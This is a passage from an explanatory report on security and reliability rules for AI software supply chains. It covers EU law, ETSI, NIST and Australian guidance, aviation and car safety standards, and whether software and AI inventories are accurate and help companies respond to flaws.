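This puts most of the work on the companies that earn money from the software, which seems fair to volunteers. But a volunteer project may still receive reports from hundreds of manufacturers and have nobody to handle them. The duty to share fixes should help if maintainers have time to review them.

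A high-risk AI system can fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. If it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its declaration of conformity shows this, the EU also treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. It must still meet that article's accuracy and robustness requirements separately. A fully patched system could therefore satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act's security rules but break the AI Act's accuracy rules because its compiler causes wrong answers.

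### Standards and guidance outside these laws

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard for everyone in the AI supply chain. According to AI News, the standard requires developers and the organisations that run AI systems to keep an inventory of their assets, including how the assets depend on and connect to each other. They also need a recovery plan that can restore a known good state after an attack. An organisation that chooses poorly documented models or components must justify that choice.

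In the United States, NIST's Cyber AI Profile, first published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. That framework already includes inventorying hardware and software and managing risks from suppliers. NIST also proposed control overlays in August 2025, which select and adapt detailed security controls for particular uses, such as a generative AI assistant or a team of agents. The controls come from a catalogue that covers component inventories and repairing flaws. Federal agencies have to use that catalogue, so the overlays may influence what they demand from AI suppliers.

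The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) gives the most direct advice about inventories. It tells organisations to require both an AI bill of materials and an ordinary SBOM, and to map vulnerabilities to what they run. It also recommends checking suppliers' software, having suppliers report flaws, and writing security duties into contracts. Agencies from seven other countries, including the UK and the US, co-released the guidance. A small customer may struggle to get such terms from a large AI company, but a government department has a better chance.

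### Compilers and chips in aircraft and cars

None of these documents requires evidence that a compiler translates a model correctly. Standards for aircraft and cars go further because a wrong calculation in those systems can kill people.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets stricter requirements for software whose failure would do more harm. A library in the program has to meet the same requirements as the rest, whoever wrote it. Developers usually test the compiled program rather than prove that the compiler is correct. For the most critical software, they also examine any machine code they cannot trace to the source code.

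A companion standard, DO-330, covers tools that replace or reduce a required check. It requires the most evidence for tools that could introduce an error into the aircraft's software, and less for tools that could only fail to detect one. A separate standard, DO-254, covers complex electronic hardware.

Under the car industry's ISO 26262 standard, developers assess whether a malfunction in each tool could introduce or hide an error and, if so, how likely later checks are to catch it. A compiler can introduce errors, so it needs more evidence to qualify it for use unless thorough tests of the compiled program would almost certainly reveal them. Google's XLA compiler would rate poorly on error detection in Anthropic's case, because its bug got past Anthropic's tests.

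ISO 26262 also sets targets for random hardware failures. For the most critical functions, the target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. ByteDance detected silent data corruption about once in 1.9 million GPU-hours:

1 / 1,900,000 ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

That is about 50 times the car target. The rates measure different things, since most of ByteDance's incidents caused no visible failure and the target counts only failures that could make the car dangerous. But the comparison shows why a carmaker could not use such a GPU to control the brakes without extra hardware or software to catch its errors.

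These methods assume that developers can specify what each part should do. Neural-network operators often have no such specification, which is why chips could give different results for division by zero without any of them being clearly wrong.

A working group of the ONNX project, with participants from Airbus and the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry, is trying to close this gap with a safety-related profile of the model format. The profile would define precisely what each operator does and restrict or rule out ambiguous cases. The group also plans a reference implementation that developers could compare with their own. With such a profile, differential testing could check results against a defined correct answer, but each manufacturer would still have to show that its kernels and chips produce that answer.

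Applying aviation practice to a large language model's whole stack would be very expensive, because the stack has hundreds of operators and changes every few weeks. A developer could more realistically freeze a small set of operators for one critical use and collect evidence for those.

### Are the inventories accurate, and do they help?

CISA writes that tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data, but it gives no measurements. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared four popular inventory tools in *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation*. All four left out dependencies, and their lists differed. The tools may have improved since then, but a company should still compare its list with what is installed. CISA suggests analysing the finished program to find components missing from the list.

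There is less evidence about how widely companies use AI inventories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) reports growing interest in them and describes efforts within OWASP, a software security organisation, to explore open-source tools for producing them. Neither is evidence that many companies check their AI inventories regularly.

One objection is that inventories create paperwork without reducing incidents. A company can produce the required file once a year, store it and never search it. Even regular searches may come too late. A scanner that relied on CVE records could not have detected the Transformers flaw until almost three months after the fix. Users who updated promptly were protected without an inventory.

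CISA replies that inventories shorten the response once a flaw is public, because a company can immediately see which systems contain the component. The LiteLLM attacks support this, since a company with a current inventory could have found every machine with version 1.82.8 in minutes and begun replacing the stolen passwords and keys. The inventory would not have stopped the theft, but it could have given attackers less time to use what they took.

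The objection therefore applies more to a list that nobody uses than to one connected to a scanner and a repair process. Nobody seems to have shown that companies with inventories suffer fewer AI incidents. Any such effect would be hard to measure, because careful companies are more likely both to keep inventories and to install updates quickly. A more practical test would compare how long similar companies with and without inventories take to find and repair every affected machine after the same advisory.
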